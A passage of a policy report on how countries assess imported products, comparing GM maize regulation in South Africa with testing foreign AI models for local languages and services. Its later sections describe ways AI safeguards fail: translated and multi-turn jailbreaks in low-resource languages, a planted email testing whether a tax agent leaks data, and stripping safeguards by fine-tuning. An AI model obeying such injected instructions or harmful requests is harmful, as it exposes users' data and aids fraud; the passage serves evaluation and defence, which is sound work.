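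| Protein safety | Compares the new protein with known toxins and allergens, tests how quickly digestive enzymes break it down, and gives mice a large dose | How much of the crop people eat and how they prepare it |
| Composition | Measures nutrients and natural toxins in the modified crop and its unmodified parent | Whether people depend on the crop for particular nutrients |
| Feeding studies | Feeds the grain to rats, often for 90 days, and to fast-growing chickens | Whether the results apply to people who eat it every day |
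| Field trials | Grows the crop beside its parent at several sites and compares growth, yield and pest damage | How local pests, soils, weather and farming practices differ from those at the sites |

Dossiers look alike because regulators have agreed on much of their content. The food-safety part generally follows a 2003 guideline from the Codex Alimentarius Commission, the UN body that sets food standards. Applicants and assessors use consensus documents from the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, for the biology and composition of each crop. The documents on maize describe how the plant pollinates, which wild relatives it can cross with, and which nutrients to measure. Many of the animal studies also follow the OECD's test methods and its rules on good laboratory practice, which require laboratories to keep their original records and submit to inspection.

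A common format greatly helps a small office. An assessor who has never worked on maize can check the company's figure for a nutrient against the normal range. Officials can compare one application with another, or with an assessment from abroad. The inspection rules also make it harder for a laboratory to invent results.

Maize varieties vary so much that a modified plant can differ consistently from its own parent and still fall within the normal range for maize. An assessor who checks only the range will miss this difference, which may deserve attention. A file can also look finished when an important local question has been missed, because a company can fill in every standard heading without having tested the insects that will feed on the crop in the importing country. Inspectors who check a laboratory's records cannot tell from them whether the company chose the right experiment.

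### South Africa's drought-tolerant maize

Monsanto's application in South Africa for a modified maize, MON87460, led to ten years of argument over whether officials had examined the company's data properly. The maize was modified to lose less of its yield when water is short. It carries a soil bacterium's gene for CspB, a protein that helps cells keep working under stress. A second bacterial gene makes the plant's cells resistant to the antibiotic kanamycin, which let Monsanto's scientists pick out the cells that had taken up the new DNA.

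The chronology comes mainly from the South African Supreme Court of Appeal's judgment in *African Centre for Biodiversity NPC v Minister of Agriculture, Forestry and Fisheries* (2024). Monsanto advertised its application in three newspapers in March and April 2014 and submitted it on 14 July. Nobody commented. An Advisory Committee of scientists recommended approval on 17 December, and the Executive Council, which makes the decisions, granted the permit on 12 June 2015 (15 June according to the earlier High Court judgment). The council's five members were four people from government departments and the chair of the Advisory Committee.

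The African Centre for Biodiversity, an advocacy group, had been contesting applications for MON87460 since 2007 but missed the newspaper notices. It appealed on 7 August 2015 and submitted criticisms from its own experts. A majority of the Appeal Board dismissed the appeal on 1 September 2016, and the agriculture minister confirmed the dismissal that December. The group went to the High Court in April 2017 and lost in June 2023, but won in the Supreme Court of Appeal on 22 October 2024.

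The group mainly argued that officials had accepted Monsanto's data at face value. Its experts pointed to gaps in the data. Monsanto's own tests had found a fragment of CspB that resisted pepsin, a stomach enzyme. Proteins that survive digestion are more likely to cause allergies, so the experts wanted further tests, for instance with blood serum or in animals. The data also showed high levels of the protein in pollen, but Monsanto had not studied whether the pollen could cause allergic reactions. On the maize as food, the file contained only summaries of a few animal studies, and the experts said nothing in it dealt with cooked maize in South African diets. Monsanto had aggregated the field-trial results and given too little detail to interpret them.

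These objections vary in strength. Resistance to pepsin is a standard reason for more testing under the Codex guideline, so the experts were holding Monsanto to a test that regulators already used. The complaint that chickens ate raw maize is weaker, because cooking tends to break proteins down and raw grain may be the harder test. But a local assessor had good reason to ask how much maize people eat, because many South Africans eat maize porridge every day, in amounts that a regulator in a country where maize is mainly animal feed would have no reason to consider.

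In the High Court, Judge Tolmay accepted the evidence of the state's and Monsanto's experts that the maize was safe, and found that the Executive Council had considered the application properly. This did not settle which experts were right. Nobody had given oral evidence or faced cross-examination, and under South African procedure, a judge deciding such a case on paper must generally accept the respondents' version of disputed facts unless it is clearly untenable.

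The Supreme Court of Appeal overturned the approval on a narrower point. South Africa's law on modified organisms requires the Executive Council to determine whether each applicant must submit an environmental impact assessment and an assessment of socio-economic considerations. The court found no record that the council had made this determination. The state's lawyers argued that the judges could infer it. The judges thought the evidence suggested otherwise, because a dissenting member of the Appeal Board had written that there was no sign anyone had asked Monsanto for such an assessment. They set aside the approval and both appeal decisions and sent the application back to the council.

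The court also said that the precautionary principle "was triggered and ought to have been applied". It described this principle as requiring decision-makers to be cautious and take protective measures where there is evidence of possible environmental harm. The court criticized how officials had approached the decision, but it did not find the maize unsafe or adopt the group's claim that officials had taken Monsanto's word for everything.

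Tolmay's earlier judgment contains most of the case against the ruling. The state had argued that environmental law requires an impact assessment only for activities on an official list, and that local trials had shown no threat to native species or the environment. If the state was right, the council could make the missing determination, decide that Monsanto need not submit anything, and approve the same maize on the same data. Tolmay also set a stricter test for the precautionary principle. It would apply only if there were both a threat of serious or irreversible damage and considerable scientific uncertainty. The evidence for the threat also had to go beyond speculation.

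The appeal court's reasoning on precaution is also open to criticism. After setting out the group's arguments about Monsanto's data, the judges wrote that these issues "need hardly detain us", because the missing determination was enough to decide the case. Three paragraphs later they stated that the precautionary principle had been triggered, "as addressed above". They had explained the principle at length but had not used the disputed studies to show why it applied to this maize. The judgment gives future regulators little guidance on how much uncertainty triggers the principle.

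The court has the stronger argument about the missing determination. The law required the council to make one, and a one-line minute would have proved that it had. Yet the government could defend the omission only by asking the judges to guess. The losing side's last resort was to ask the Constitutional Court, the country's highest, for leave to appeal. In the decade between the application and the appeal ruling, no court decided whether Monsanto's studies were good enough.

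### Stem borers that stopped dying

South Africa's earlier experience with insect-resistant maize is better evidence of what a company's data can miss, because farmers grew the crop long enough to find out. They began planting it commercially in 1998. The maize makes Cry1Ab, a protein from the bacterium *Bacillus thuringiensis* (Bt) that kills certain caterpillars. American companies had developed such maize mainly to control the European corn borer, a major pest in North America. In South Africa its targets were the spotted stem borer and the African maize stem borer, *Busseola fusca*, which does not live in North America.

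Regulators everywhere knew that pests could become resistant. The usual defence was to have farmers plant a refuge, a block of ordinary maize where susceptible insects survive. Suppose one in a thousand copies of a gene in the pest population gives resistance. Each insect inherits two copies of the gene, so about one in a million has two resistant copies and about one in 500 has only one. If the modified maize kills every insect with only one resistant copy, the few survivors will nearly always mate with susceptible insects from the refuge. Their offspring will have one resistant copy each and die on the modified maize, so resistance will spread slowly. If insects with one resistant copy survive, there will initially be about 2,000 times as many resistant survivors, and their offspring can also live on the modified maize.

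The strategy therefore works only if the maize is toxic enough to kill insects with one copy of the resistance gene and farmers plant the refuge. An early sign that the maize might not be toxic enough came in 1999, when the South African entomologist J. B. J. van Rensburg published tests in which Bt maize controlled *Busseola fusca* less well than it controlled the spotted stem borer. In 2007 he reported that *Busseola fusca* larvae from the Christiana area were surviving on Bt maize. Kruger and colleagues (2009) surveyed farmers at the nearby Vaalharts irrigation scheme and found that many had not planted refuges in the early years. Campagne and colleagues (2013) then crossed resistant and susceptible insects and found that resistance was dominant, meaning that a single copy of the gene was enough for an insect to survive. By then, seed companies had begun replacing the maize with a type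 that makes two Bt proteins.

Local testing before approval could have caught part of this. Feeding the maize to *Busseola fusca* larvae from several districts would have shown whether it killed them as reliably as it killed the American pest. The experiment is fairly cheap, and a poor result would have justified larger refuges or a delay. But a trial of one or two seasons could not have shown resistance evolving over eight years, and no laboratory test would have revealed that farmers were skipping the refuge. To detect these problems, officials needed to inspect farms and collect insects every season after approval. Even an accurate dossier from North America would not have provided any of this information.

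### When can a country use another country's field trials?

Using test results from one country in another's risk assessment is called data transportability. Garcia-Alonso and colleagues argued for it in a 2014 paper in *Transgenic Research*. A field trial compares a modified plant with its unmodified parent in the same soil and weather. If the two behave alike across a wide range of conditions, regulators have little reason to expect a difference in another place with similar conditions. Repeating the trial in every country would then take time and money without reducing uncertainty.

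This reasoning works well for the plant's own features, such as its height, flowering date or tendency to drop seed. It works less well where the risk depends on something absent from the trial sites. American trials, for example, would contain no *Busseola fusca*, however many were run. An assessor therefore has to check what each study measured and whether the importing country differs in a way that could change the result. Drought tolerance needs particular care, since its effect depends on when the rain fails and how badly.

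More than two decades after the Protocol entered into force, its members have not agreed on how far to rely on foreign data. Their scientific advisers met in Panama City in October 2025 to prepare decisions for the following year. A negotiating draft from that meeting, the Convention on Biological Diversity's *Risk assessment and risk management of living modified organisms* (2025), would only have invited governments to send in their experiences of data transportability, along with those of the Protocol's simplified procedures and of regional agreements between governments, for the members to consider at a later meeting.

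### The dispute over guidance

Annex III gives assessors a method but few details, and governments have argued for years over whether to add more. Detailed guidance can help countries that rely on developer data by listing the questions assessors should ask about a particular kind of organism. Exporting countries have worried that such a list could become a set of requirements that slows trade.

An expert group spent about eight years on a general guide to assessing modified organisms. Governments commended its progress in 2012, but the Convention on Biological Diversity's *Risk assessment and risk management (Articles 15 and 16)* recorded their understanding that the guide was not prescriptive and imposed no obligations. When governments considered the guide again in 2016, risk assessment became the most divisive issue of the meeting, according to the advocacy group Third World Network.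 Many developed countries, and some developing ones with biotechnology and trade interests, opposed the developing countries that wanted the guide. Governments only took note of it, which is weaker than endorsing it.

In October 2024, at a meeting in Cali, Colombia, they found it easier to agree on a narrower subject, gene drives. These are genetic changes designed to spread through a wild population, for example to reduce the number of mosquitoes that carry malaria. The Convention on Biological Diversity's *Risk assessment and risk management* (2024) welcomed voluntary guidance on assessing organisms that contain them. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin (2024) reported that Malawi, speaking for the African Group, called the guidance fit for purpose and pointed to the continuing deaths from malaria. But Sirinathsinghji and Lim (2024), in *Biosafety Protocol's guidance on LMOs containing engineered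 gene drives welcomed*, reported civil-society concerns that the guidance, which was meant to help countries check developers' work, was not precautionary enough, and questions about possible conflicts of interest among those who wrote it.

The Cali meeting also set up a new expert group to decide which subjects needed guidance next, and the group chose seven. It wanted full guidance on modified fish, modified microorganisms, modified algae, and organisms that carry gene-editing machinery to control pests or diseases. It proposed shorter technical notes on long-term and cumulative effects, the use of modified organisms in centres of origin and traditional farming, and ways to turn broad protection goals into things an assessor can measure.

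At the Panama City talks, many governments from Africa, Asia, Latin America and Europe supported more guidance, but New Zealand, Brazil and Panama did not. Lim (2025) reports in *Discussions on risk assessment of living modified organisms stuck in a loop* that Brazil feared new trade barriers and that Panama, the host, also opposed any further expert group. Lim writes for Third World Network, which favours stricter rules, and blames a small minority for blocking progress. But in the same account, Uganda, Zimbabwe and Namibia wanted the meeting to concentrate on building capacity instead, so the division was not simply between importers and exporters.

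The preference of those three African governments is understandable, since many countries lack the staff to use existing guidance. But guidance is easy to share once experts have written it, and an assessor trained on maize has no obvious way to judge a modified fish that could escape into a river. Supporters of the guidance argued that countries could have both. The advisers sent the 2026 meeting a text full of square brackets, which mark wording that governments have not agreed on. The text proposed at most two new guides and left their subjects open.

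The members met in Yerevan in October 2026, where governments negotiated decisions on subjects including risk assessment of modified organisms, according to the Convention on Biological Diversity's *UN Biodiversity Conference charts Yerevan Pathway to accelerate global action for nature* (2026). Third World Network's *TWN Info Service on Biodiversity and Traditional Knowledge* (2026) reports that they will now develop guidance on modified fish. The official history of the fish discussions starts with a meeting in 2014, 12 years before the decision to begin writing guidance. A country that receives an application for a modified fish before the guidance is ready will have to rely on Annex III and whatever information the company submits.

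### How far can a critical reader get without a laboratory?

Regulators have good reasons to rely on developers' data. Repeating a 90-day rat study or a season of trials at ten sites would use up a small regulator's budget, usually for little benefit. Laboratories that follow good practice already keep records that inspectors can check. It would also be unfair to make taxpayers in a poor country pay to test a product that a large company hopes to sell there.

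A regulator can repeat some tests without repeating them all. The larvae test for stem borers would have cost a small fraction of a full dossier. A regulator that can afford only one experiment should choose the one whose result is most likely to change under local conditions. Under Article 15, the government can charge the applicant for it.

Defenders also point out that other regulators have usually seen the data first. Tolmay noted that 17 countries, including the United States, Japan and South Korea, had approved MON87460, as had the European Union. These approvals are useful evidence, because one of so many teams is likely to notice a basic error in a dossier. But the regulators were reading largely the same company's studies, so the approvals are not 17 independent tests. Some regulators were also answering a different question. The European Union approved the maize for import as food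 and feed but not for planting, so its decision is little evidence of how the maize would affect South African fields. An official who wants to use a foreign approval needs the assessment behind it, including the questions the other regulator asked and the answers it received.

The third argument is that a good reader can find gaps in the data without a laboratory, and South Africa offers support for it. The African Centre for Biodiversity's experts ran no experiments on MON87460. They found the pepsin-resistant fragment in Monsanto's results and noticed that there was no study of pollen allergy. Officials have done the same kind of work. In 2019 the agriculture minister upheld the Executive Council's refusal of a later maize that combined the MON87460 drought trait with insect resistance and herbicide tolerance. According to the African Centre for Biodiversity, the council had concluded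 that the drought gene did not protect yields when water was short. The council relied on companies for data and had approved the same drought trait four years earlier, but it still refused this application.

A regulator who only reads a company's submission can see that a study is missing but cannot supply its result, and cannot easily tell whether the company ran other trials and left them out. AI evaluators face a similar problem with system cards, in which developers choose what to report about their own models.

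To assess a dossier well, a reviewer needs the full study reports and the measurements from each trial site, because an average across ten sites can hide a failure at one. The results of Monsanto's South African field trials were confidential, and the African Centre for Biodiversity's lawyers and experts needed a court order to see them. Officials can avoid some of that trouble by challenging confidentiality claims at the start and by letting outside scientists read protected data under a nondisclosure agreement.

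No single reviewer will know enough genetics, toxicology, statistics and insect ecology to judge the whole file. A small country can borrow specialists in some of these fields from universities or neighbouring governments, as long as they declare any ties to the applicant. Knowledge of local pests, diets and farming is harder to borrow, so the money for permanent staff is best spent on people who have it.

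Reviewers also need the authority to send an application back. The Protocol's decision clock stops while they wait for an answer, so the deadline does not justify approving an incomplete application. They should record each question, the company's reply and their reason for accepting it. An appeal board or court can then see whether officials examined the evidence, and the next assessor can check the company's predictions against what farmers find in their fields.

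## Which lessons from modified crops carry over to AI models?

Biosafety lessons about money, staff and evidence apply fairly well to AI models, but those about procedure mostly do not. Officials assessing a foreign company's product, whether maize or a chatbot, need salaries that continue after grants end and data that others can check. But the Protocol's procedure depends on being able to hold a shipment at a port until officials decide whether to allow it in, and a hosted model reaches users over the internet, with no shipment to hold.

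The table compares a modified maize seed with an AI model on six points. The last column gives the likely effect on the three weaknesses of the biosafety system: dependence on donors, standard templates and reliance on developer data.

| Point | Maize seed | AI model | Likely effect in AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| What crosses the border | Seed that an inspector can sample | Questions and answers, or a file if the weights are open | More reliance on developers for hosted models, less for open weights |
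| How long a version stays in use | Often many years | Often months, sometimes with changes in between | Greater need for steady funding; templates age faster |
| What an independent test takes | At least a season for a field trial | Hours or days for many tests | Less reliance on developer data and donors |
| Who holds the material to be tested | The importing country, once it has a sample | The developer, or anyone if the weights are open | Developers can set the terms for testing hosted models |
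| How far risk depends on the place | Heavily | Little for abilities, heavily for language and institutions | Templates work for abilities but can miss local failures |
| Who must notify the importing country | The exporter, before a first shipment for planting | Nobody, under any treaty | More reliance on what developers publish; no applicant to charge |

### Seeds, files and hosted models

A ministry that wants to test a modified maize can ask for a sample and learn a good deal about the whole shipment by testing a few hundred seeds. A team evaluating a hosted model doesn't get a copy of it, so even if the team writes and runs all its own tests, it has to rely on the developer to say which version it tested.

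Open weights remove this problem. Evaluators in Nairobi and Seoul can download identical files and compare results without a greenhouse or a field station. They still need to check the service that people in their country use, because a company that hosts an open-weight model can change how it runs. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) gives the example of OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, hosted by both Together AI and Groq. Together AI disclosed the numerical precision at which it ran the model, but Groq did not. Lower precision saves memory but can alter the answers.

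Open-weight models are easy to test but also easy to copy, so a government that decides against one has little chance of keeping it out. Modified seeds were also hard to keep out. Eleven countries grew more than a million hectares of modified crops in 2012, and only five of them had adopted the crops in an orderly way under their own rules, according to the African Biosafety Network of Expertise's *Adoption Processes and Regulatory Challenges for Genetically Modified Crops in Developing Countries* (2013). In the other six, all developing countries, people smuggled seed in, released it before approval or sold unapproved varieties. Models are harder still to contain, because a farmer needs a season to multiply seed, while anyone with a fast connection can copy a model in hours. Vermeer (2024), in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, reviewed nuclear technology, the internet,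 encryption and genetic engineering, and concluded that nonphysical assets are far harder to govern than physical ones. An assessment of an open-weight model is therefore more useful for advising hospitals and schools than for trying to stop the model at the border.

### When the model changes but the name does not

South African farmers planted the same type of insect-resistant maize for years, so an assessment from the late 1990s still described their crop when stem borers became resistant to it. But an assessment of a hosted model can go out of date as soon as the developer replaces the model. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, kept the name "deepseek-chat" for ten successive releases over nineteen months, and software that called the model by that name kept working as the model changed.

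Developers can also change a service without touching the model's parameters. They may rewrite the hidden instructions that the model receives before each conversation, adjust the filter that blocks dangerous requests, or send some questions to a cheaper model. Abraham and Bucknall call such a change a silent update if it affects users and the provider does not disclose it. They examined nine companies that offer their own models through an API, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. All nine labelled versions in some way, but none let outsiders confirm that they were using the model tested in the published safety evaluation. Only Anthropic's evaluation named a fixed version that users could call, but some of its scores for dangerous capabilities were the highest across several internal versions, including some without safeguards.

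The models behind the public chatbots were even harder to identify. None of the seven companies that ran both a chatbot and an API disclosed which dated version the chatbot used. If a health ministry tested a model through the API in March, it could not tell whether nurses were using the same model through the chatbot in June.

Abraham and Bucknall worked from public documents and ordinary API access. One person did the scoring, though a co-author then checked the evidence. They found that outsiders cannot verify the match, but they did not show that companies secretly swap models. This problem can be fixed. Replicate, another hosting company, identifies each version by a code calculated from its contents, so an evaluator who records the code can later confirm that nothing has changed.

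Evaluators can detect many changes without the developer's help. A language model produces text in small pieces called tokens and gives each possible next token a probability. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes a method that repeatedly requests a single token from a model and records these probabilities. A lasting shift suggests that the model or the system running it has changed. The researchers checked 189 services hourly for more than four months and detected 37 likely changes, 34 of them in open-weight models hosted by companies. Hourly checks cost about 14 cents a year per service, compared with $146 and $332 for two older methods.

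This alarm works only if the provider reveals the probabilities, and it can't show whether a change made the model more dangerous. But a small institute could run it continuously and repeat its own tests whenever it detected a change. Biosafety officials have no method this cheap for detecting resistant insects.

AI model versions are short-lived, so a year's gap between grants harms an AI team more than it harms a biosafety office, which can usually resume work on the same files.

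### Tests that take hours

An importing country can often test an AI model faster than a modified crop. A field trial takes at least a season, so a regulator who doubts a company's result often has to accept it or delay the decision by a year. An AI evaluator who doubts a developer's score can often run a similar test within days. The country therefore has less need to rely on developer data, and an ordinary public budget may cover the cost of a repeat test.

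Testing costs and contract terms reduce the advantage. Adan and colleagues cite research showing that speakers of languages with little digital text pay more for the same useful output, and that exchange rates add uncertainty because providers charge in US dollars. A Kiswahili test can therefore cost more than its English equivalent. Six of the nine companies in Abraham and Bucknall's sample also had terms that restricted benchmarking, or could be read that way. Only Cohere's terms mentioned benchmarking explicitly. The other five had clauses against building competing products. These seem unlikely to apply to a public institute, but a cautious government lawyer might still want written permission before testing began.

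### Training for a target that moves

The method in Annex III has hardly changed since 2000, so an assessor who learned it then could use it on a new maize ten years later. The evaluation group METR measures how quickly AI abilities improve using a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported that time horizons on METR's largely software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. Public models had reached time horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks.

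At that rate, the 18 months that UNEP allowed for drafting a national framework would cover five doublings. If a team began by writing tests around one-hour tasks, models would be able to do 32-hour tasks, or about four days of skilled work, by the time it finished. Over the 28 months that countries actually took on average, the length of tasks models could do would grow more than 200-fold. Long before then, all new models would pass the team's original tests, so the tests would be useless for comparing them. Harder tests also take longer to make, since someone has to write tasks that take days to complete and find skilled people to attempt them.

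The rate seems fairly reliable. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis on the forum LessWrong, allowed for uncertainty in how long people need for each task, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. If METR's figure were 10% too short, horizons would still grow 23-fold in 18 months. The horizons themselves are less certain. A systematic error in the human times could move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which equals about four months of progress at the current rate.

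Nobody knows whether the trend will continue, and it is little guide to whether a chatbot gives safe advice in Kiswahili. A good set of medical questions in a local language could remain useful for years, as long as clinicians update the answers and nobody publishes the full set for developers to train on. The rapid change matters most for teams that want to test advanced abilities. For them, a manual like UNEP's Toolkit, which took almost three years to publish in full, would be obsolete before the last module appeared. The same training money would be better spent on several weeks a year of work on current models alongside an experienced team.

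### Which findings travel?

A model's capabilities are largely the same everywhere. If testers in London show that a model can break into a widely used type of company network, a criminal in Mombasa with the same access can use it to do the same. The Kenyan government gains little by repeating the whole experiment, but it needs to know which version of the model the testers used, which safeguards were on and how they scored the result.

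Failures in a local language, institution or fraud pattern do not carry over in this way. A model may explain a medicine correctly in English but get the dose wrong in Kiswahili. It may recognise a fake message from an American bank but miss one that imitates a Kenyan mobile-money service. Kenyan researchers wrote tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation for an international exercise in 2025, which they were better placed to do than colleagues in Singapore or London. Adan and colleagues distinguish a test's technical adequacy (its rigour and scale) from its contextual validity (how well it fits the setting it is meant to inform). A large, careful test in English can be technically excellent but have almost no contextual validity for a clinic in Kisumu.

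Findings about a model's safeguards carry over only partly from one country to another. A model that refuses a dangerous request in English may comply in a language that its developer tested less. Hosting companies can also add protections. Microsoft's Azure service, for example, applies a content filter by default that OpenAI's own API does not. Importing countries therefore need to check findings about refusals locally, even when the model's underlying abilities are the same.

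The same division exists for crops. The inserted gene is the same everywhere but the insects differ, so regulators argue over whether test data from one country can be used in another. With AI, though, more of the expensive work goes into tests whose results are useful to every country. Testing whether a model can help with biological weapons or advanced hacking takes rare specialists and sometimes privileged access. Local tests mainly need people who know the language and institutions, whom the importing country already has.

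It makes sense, then, for a few well-equipped institutes to test for dangerous abilities and publish enough detail for others to check, while each country tests how models behave in its own languages and public services. Neighbours can share some of the local tests. Kenya and Tanzania could use many of the same Kiswahili questions, though each would need its own on health guidelines and identity documents. Standard templates work well for testing dangerous abilities, because everyone is measuring the same thing. Using them for local tests could repeat the mistake made in biosafety, especially if a ministry translates an English test and leaves in questions about American insurance rules.

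### Nobody has to ask first

The Protocol's consent procedure comes from earlier practice in medicine and in the hazardous waste and pesticide trades. No treaty requires anything similar before a company offers an AI model abroad. A government may first learn of a new model from the news, when thousands of its citizens are already using it.

Without a notification, AI evaluators have no applicant to question or charge a fee. They depend more on what developers choose to publish, and public budgets or donors have to cover the cost. The one benefit is that no treaty prescribes which headings a file must have, so evaluators can start with their own questions.

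### The case against the comparison

Other writers have looked to biotechnology for lessons about AI, often with domestic regulation in mind. Yusoff (2025) argues in *Regulating High-Risk Technologies* that Australia should borrow from its Gene Technology Act, which prohibits work with modified organisms unless it falls into a permitted category. Under that Act, an independent regulator assesses the risks, whereas the European Union's AI Act leaves much of that work to companies. In *Australia has led the way regulating gene technology for over 20 years*, Powles points out that the regulator kept oversight of molecular biology while exempting low-risk uses, even though its methods had spread widely, in response to the objection that AI has already spread too far. Powles supervised Yusoff's article, so their views are not independent.

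Their argument supports having a strong public assessor, but it is less helpful to an importing country. The Australian law is attractive partly because it covers research and development as well as finished products, and a country where nobody builds frontier models has no such research to oversee.

Critics of the Protocol think it sets a bad example. Ludlow, Falck-Zepeda and Smyth call it one of the biggest barriers to innovation in biotechnology, especially for countries short of food, and say that scientists now agree that the crops are safe. If they are right, a similar AI treaty could keep useful medical or farming tools from the people who need them most. That is a good reason to be wary of copying the consent procedure, but how governments paid and trained their assessors is still worth studying. Agreement that the crops are safe also does not establish whether AI models are.

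A deeper difficulty is that a general-purpose model has thousands of uses and no obvious baseline for comparison, whereas a modified maize has one or two new traits and can be compared with its ordinary parent. Yusoff notes that an AI system's risks can also change depending on who develops or applies it. Vermeer found that none of the four historical cases was a perfect analogue for AI. Evaluators can partly address the difficulty by assessing one use at a time and comparing the model with what people would otherwise rely on, such as a web search or a printed drug guide.

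The most serious objection is that biosafety capacity probably faded mainly from lack of use, whereas AI evaluators will always have models to test. The failures in biosafety may therefore be a poor guide to their prospects. This is a strong argument, and evaluators' skills need not fade for want of practice. But Namibia's inspectors were idle because nobody needed a decision from them, and AI evaluators could also find that nobody needs their decisions. With no notification to answer, a team could test every major release and still have no ministry waiting for its results. Its budget would then be as hard to defend as that of a biosafety committee with no applications.

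## What can a country without a frontier lab test for itself?

A country without a frontier lab can find out through its own tests most of what it needs to know about how an imported model handles its languages, laws and public services. Nearly all of these tests need only API access, and the main expense is people's time. Tests for advanced hacking or biological weapons capabilities are much harder to run. No country can count on testing a closed model before release unless the developer agrees.

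An AI team doesn't receive an exporter's application that defines what to assess, so it should start by finding someone with a decision to make. According to the AI Security Institute's summary, the French member of the international network similarly advises evaluators with few resources to establish who will use the result and what finding would change the next step. They should then run a light test to see whether a deeper one is worthwhile. A health ministry choosing a chatbot for rural clinics might begin with 30 questions. If the model gets the dose of a malaria drug wrong in five of them, the ministry may not need to run a longer test of 500 questions.

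### What an API is enough for

To test for harmful answers, evaluators write requests that the model should refuse and count how often it complies. One request might ask for a text message that imitates a mobile-money company and tricks people into revealing their PINs. People who know local frauds and slang should write these requests, because a translated American scam may not resemble anything a Kenyan criminal would try.

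Accuracy tests need an answer key. A question about a tenant's notice period or the treatment of malaria in pregnancy has a right answer in national law or guidelines, but that answer can change, so a lawyer or clinician has to confirm and date each one. It helps to record separately the chatbot's wrong answers that would be right in another country, because the ministry can often correct those by giving the chatbot the national guideline to consult.

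Agents take more preparation to test. Suppose a revenue authority wants to know whether an AI agent can file tax returns for small traders. The team builds a copy of the filing website with invented taxpayers, gives the agent a set of accounts and checks the return it submits. The team can also plant an email telling the agent to send a trader's identity number to a stranger, and see whether it does. API access is enough because the team supplies the website and can record every action the agent takes on it.

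In all these cases, the team should test the product that people will use. Singapore AISI's *How should evaluators test AI systems as opposed to models* reports that discussions among the network's directors in December 2025 highlighted the need for a test to fit its setting, purpose and audience and to reflect how real users behave. A clinic's chatbot may combine a foreign model with a national drug list and a local company's filter, and any of the three could cause a wrong answer. The model's developer has probably never seen this combination, so the importing country is better placed to test it.

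Poor technique can make a model look safer or less able than it is. The network's shared guidance, NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), warns that a model may have abilities that it does not display under default settings. Evaluators who want to know the most a model can do may have to rewrite their prompts several times. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages*, a review from August 2026, describes work by Pattnayak and Chowdhuri on 12 Indian languages, which found that prompts that required answers in a strict computer-readable format raised the number of refusals without stopping attacks. This gives small teams a reason to distrust a high refusal count until they have read some of the conversations.

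### Where safeguards are weaker

Local-language testing deserves priority because safeguards have often worked less well in other languages than in English, and developers' own tests may miss the difference. Researchers call a language low-resource when little digital text exists in it. Some set the threshold at 0.1% of Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages. Kiswahili falls below that threshold despite its many speakers.

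In 2023, translating a harmful English request into a low-resource language got past GPT-4's safeguards 79% of the time, compared with less than 15% for high-resource languages. *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets* (Onuoha, Sunu and Sikiru, 2026) cites a new study by Marx and Dunaiski, which found that a single translated request now seldom works on commercial models. But when they spread the request over several turns of conversation, the models gave harmful responses in about 42% to 71% of cases, depending on the model and language. A ministry that tested these models only with single translated requests would probably rate them well and miss this weakness.

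Even on simpler tests, the gap is still large in some open-weight models. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) tested three models, from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families, in 23 languages. The models refused 87.9% of harmful requests in high-resource languages and 43.9% in low-resource ones. These figures matter to a government that plans to save money by hosting an open model, though they do not describe the best closed models.

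One likely reason for the gap is a lack of data. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (2026) cites a survey in which 113 of 144 safety datasets were in English only. Onuoha and colleagues examined 20 datasets that cover Hausa, Kiswahili or French and found no native-language material on self-harm or sexual content in Hausa or Kiswahili. Some material that its creators attributed to native speakers was machine-translated from English. In one project that used the same translation process for both African languages, the Hausa text fell below the project's own quality threshold, while the Kiswahili text passed comfortably.

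A developer's statement that it tested a model in 14 languages is weak evidence about how the model behaves in any one of them. The Hausa portion might be a few hundred machine-translated prompts that one person checked. Onuoha and colleagues recommend judging each language separately. A national team can do this for its own languages more easily than a developer can for all 14.

Bad translations can also mislead the national team. Marx and Dunaiski found that translation quality explained most of the remaining differences between languages in how often attacks succeeded. An attack may fail because the translation garbled it, and the evaluator could mistake the failure for a working safeguard. *UbuntuGuard* (2026), a benchmark in ten African languages, reduces the problem by starting from prompts that people in the region supplied. These were then translated with Google Translate, and reviewers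 checked a subset of the results. The benchmark is a useful starting point for a ministry, as long as fluent speakers read every prompt before the ministry relies on it.

### What open weights add

When a model processes a sentence, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers. Evaluators who have the model's weights on their own computers can read these numbers and look for patterns. For example, they might run harmful and harmless English requests through the model, find a consistent difference between the numbers for the two groups, and measure how strongly the same difference appears when the requests are in Hausa.

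*The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) applied this kind of method to Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Kiswahili. In most combinations of model and language, harmful requests produced less than 10% of the signal associated with refusal in English. Literal translations and locally adapted versions of a request had nearly the same internal representation, which suggests that the models represented the meaning of the requests but did not link it to refusal.

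The study of 23 languages supports this explanation. A pattern learned from high-resource languages still separated harmful from harmless requests in low-resource ones, but the harmful requests scored lower on it, so fewer reached the range in which the model refuses. The researchers then adjusted the threshold using only a few examples in the target language, without retraining the model. When they compared methods, they gave each one 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples per language. Adjusting the threshold with high-resource data alone helped Qwen and Gemma, while Llama benefited from examples in the target language.

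This is useful for a government that hosts its own model, because its evaluators can examine the weights. If the model complies too often with harmful requests in Hausa, they could find that it already detects the harm, and try an inexpensive repair. Evaluators with only an API would see just the excessive compliance, and might recommend another model or a long programme of data collection.

Open weights also allow fine-tuning, or training a finished model further on a modest number of new examples. A team can fine-tune a model to improve its Kiswahili, then check whether this has weakened its refusals. The team can also deliberately remove the safeguards and test what the model does without them, since a criminal who downloads the model could do the same. If the altered model writes convincing fraud messages in Kiswahili, the original's refusals offer the public little protection. The team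 must keep the altered copy secure.

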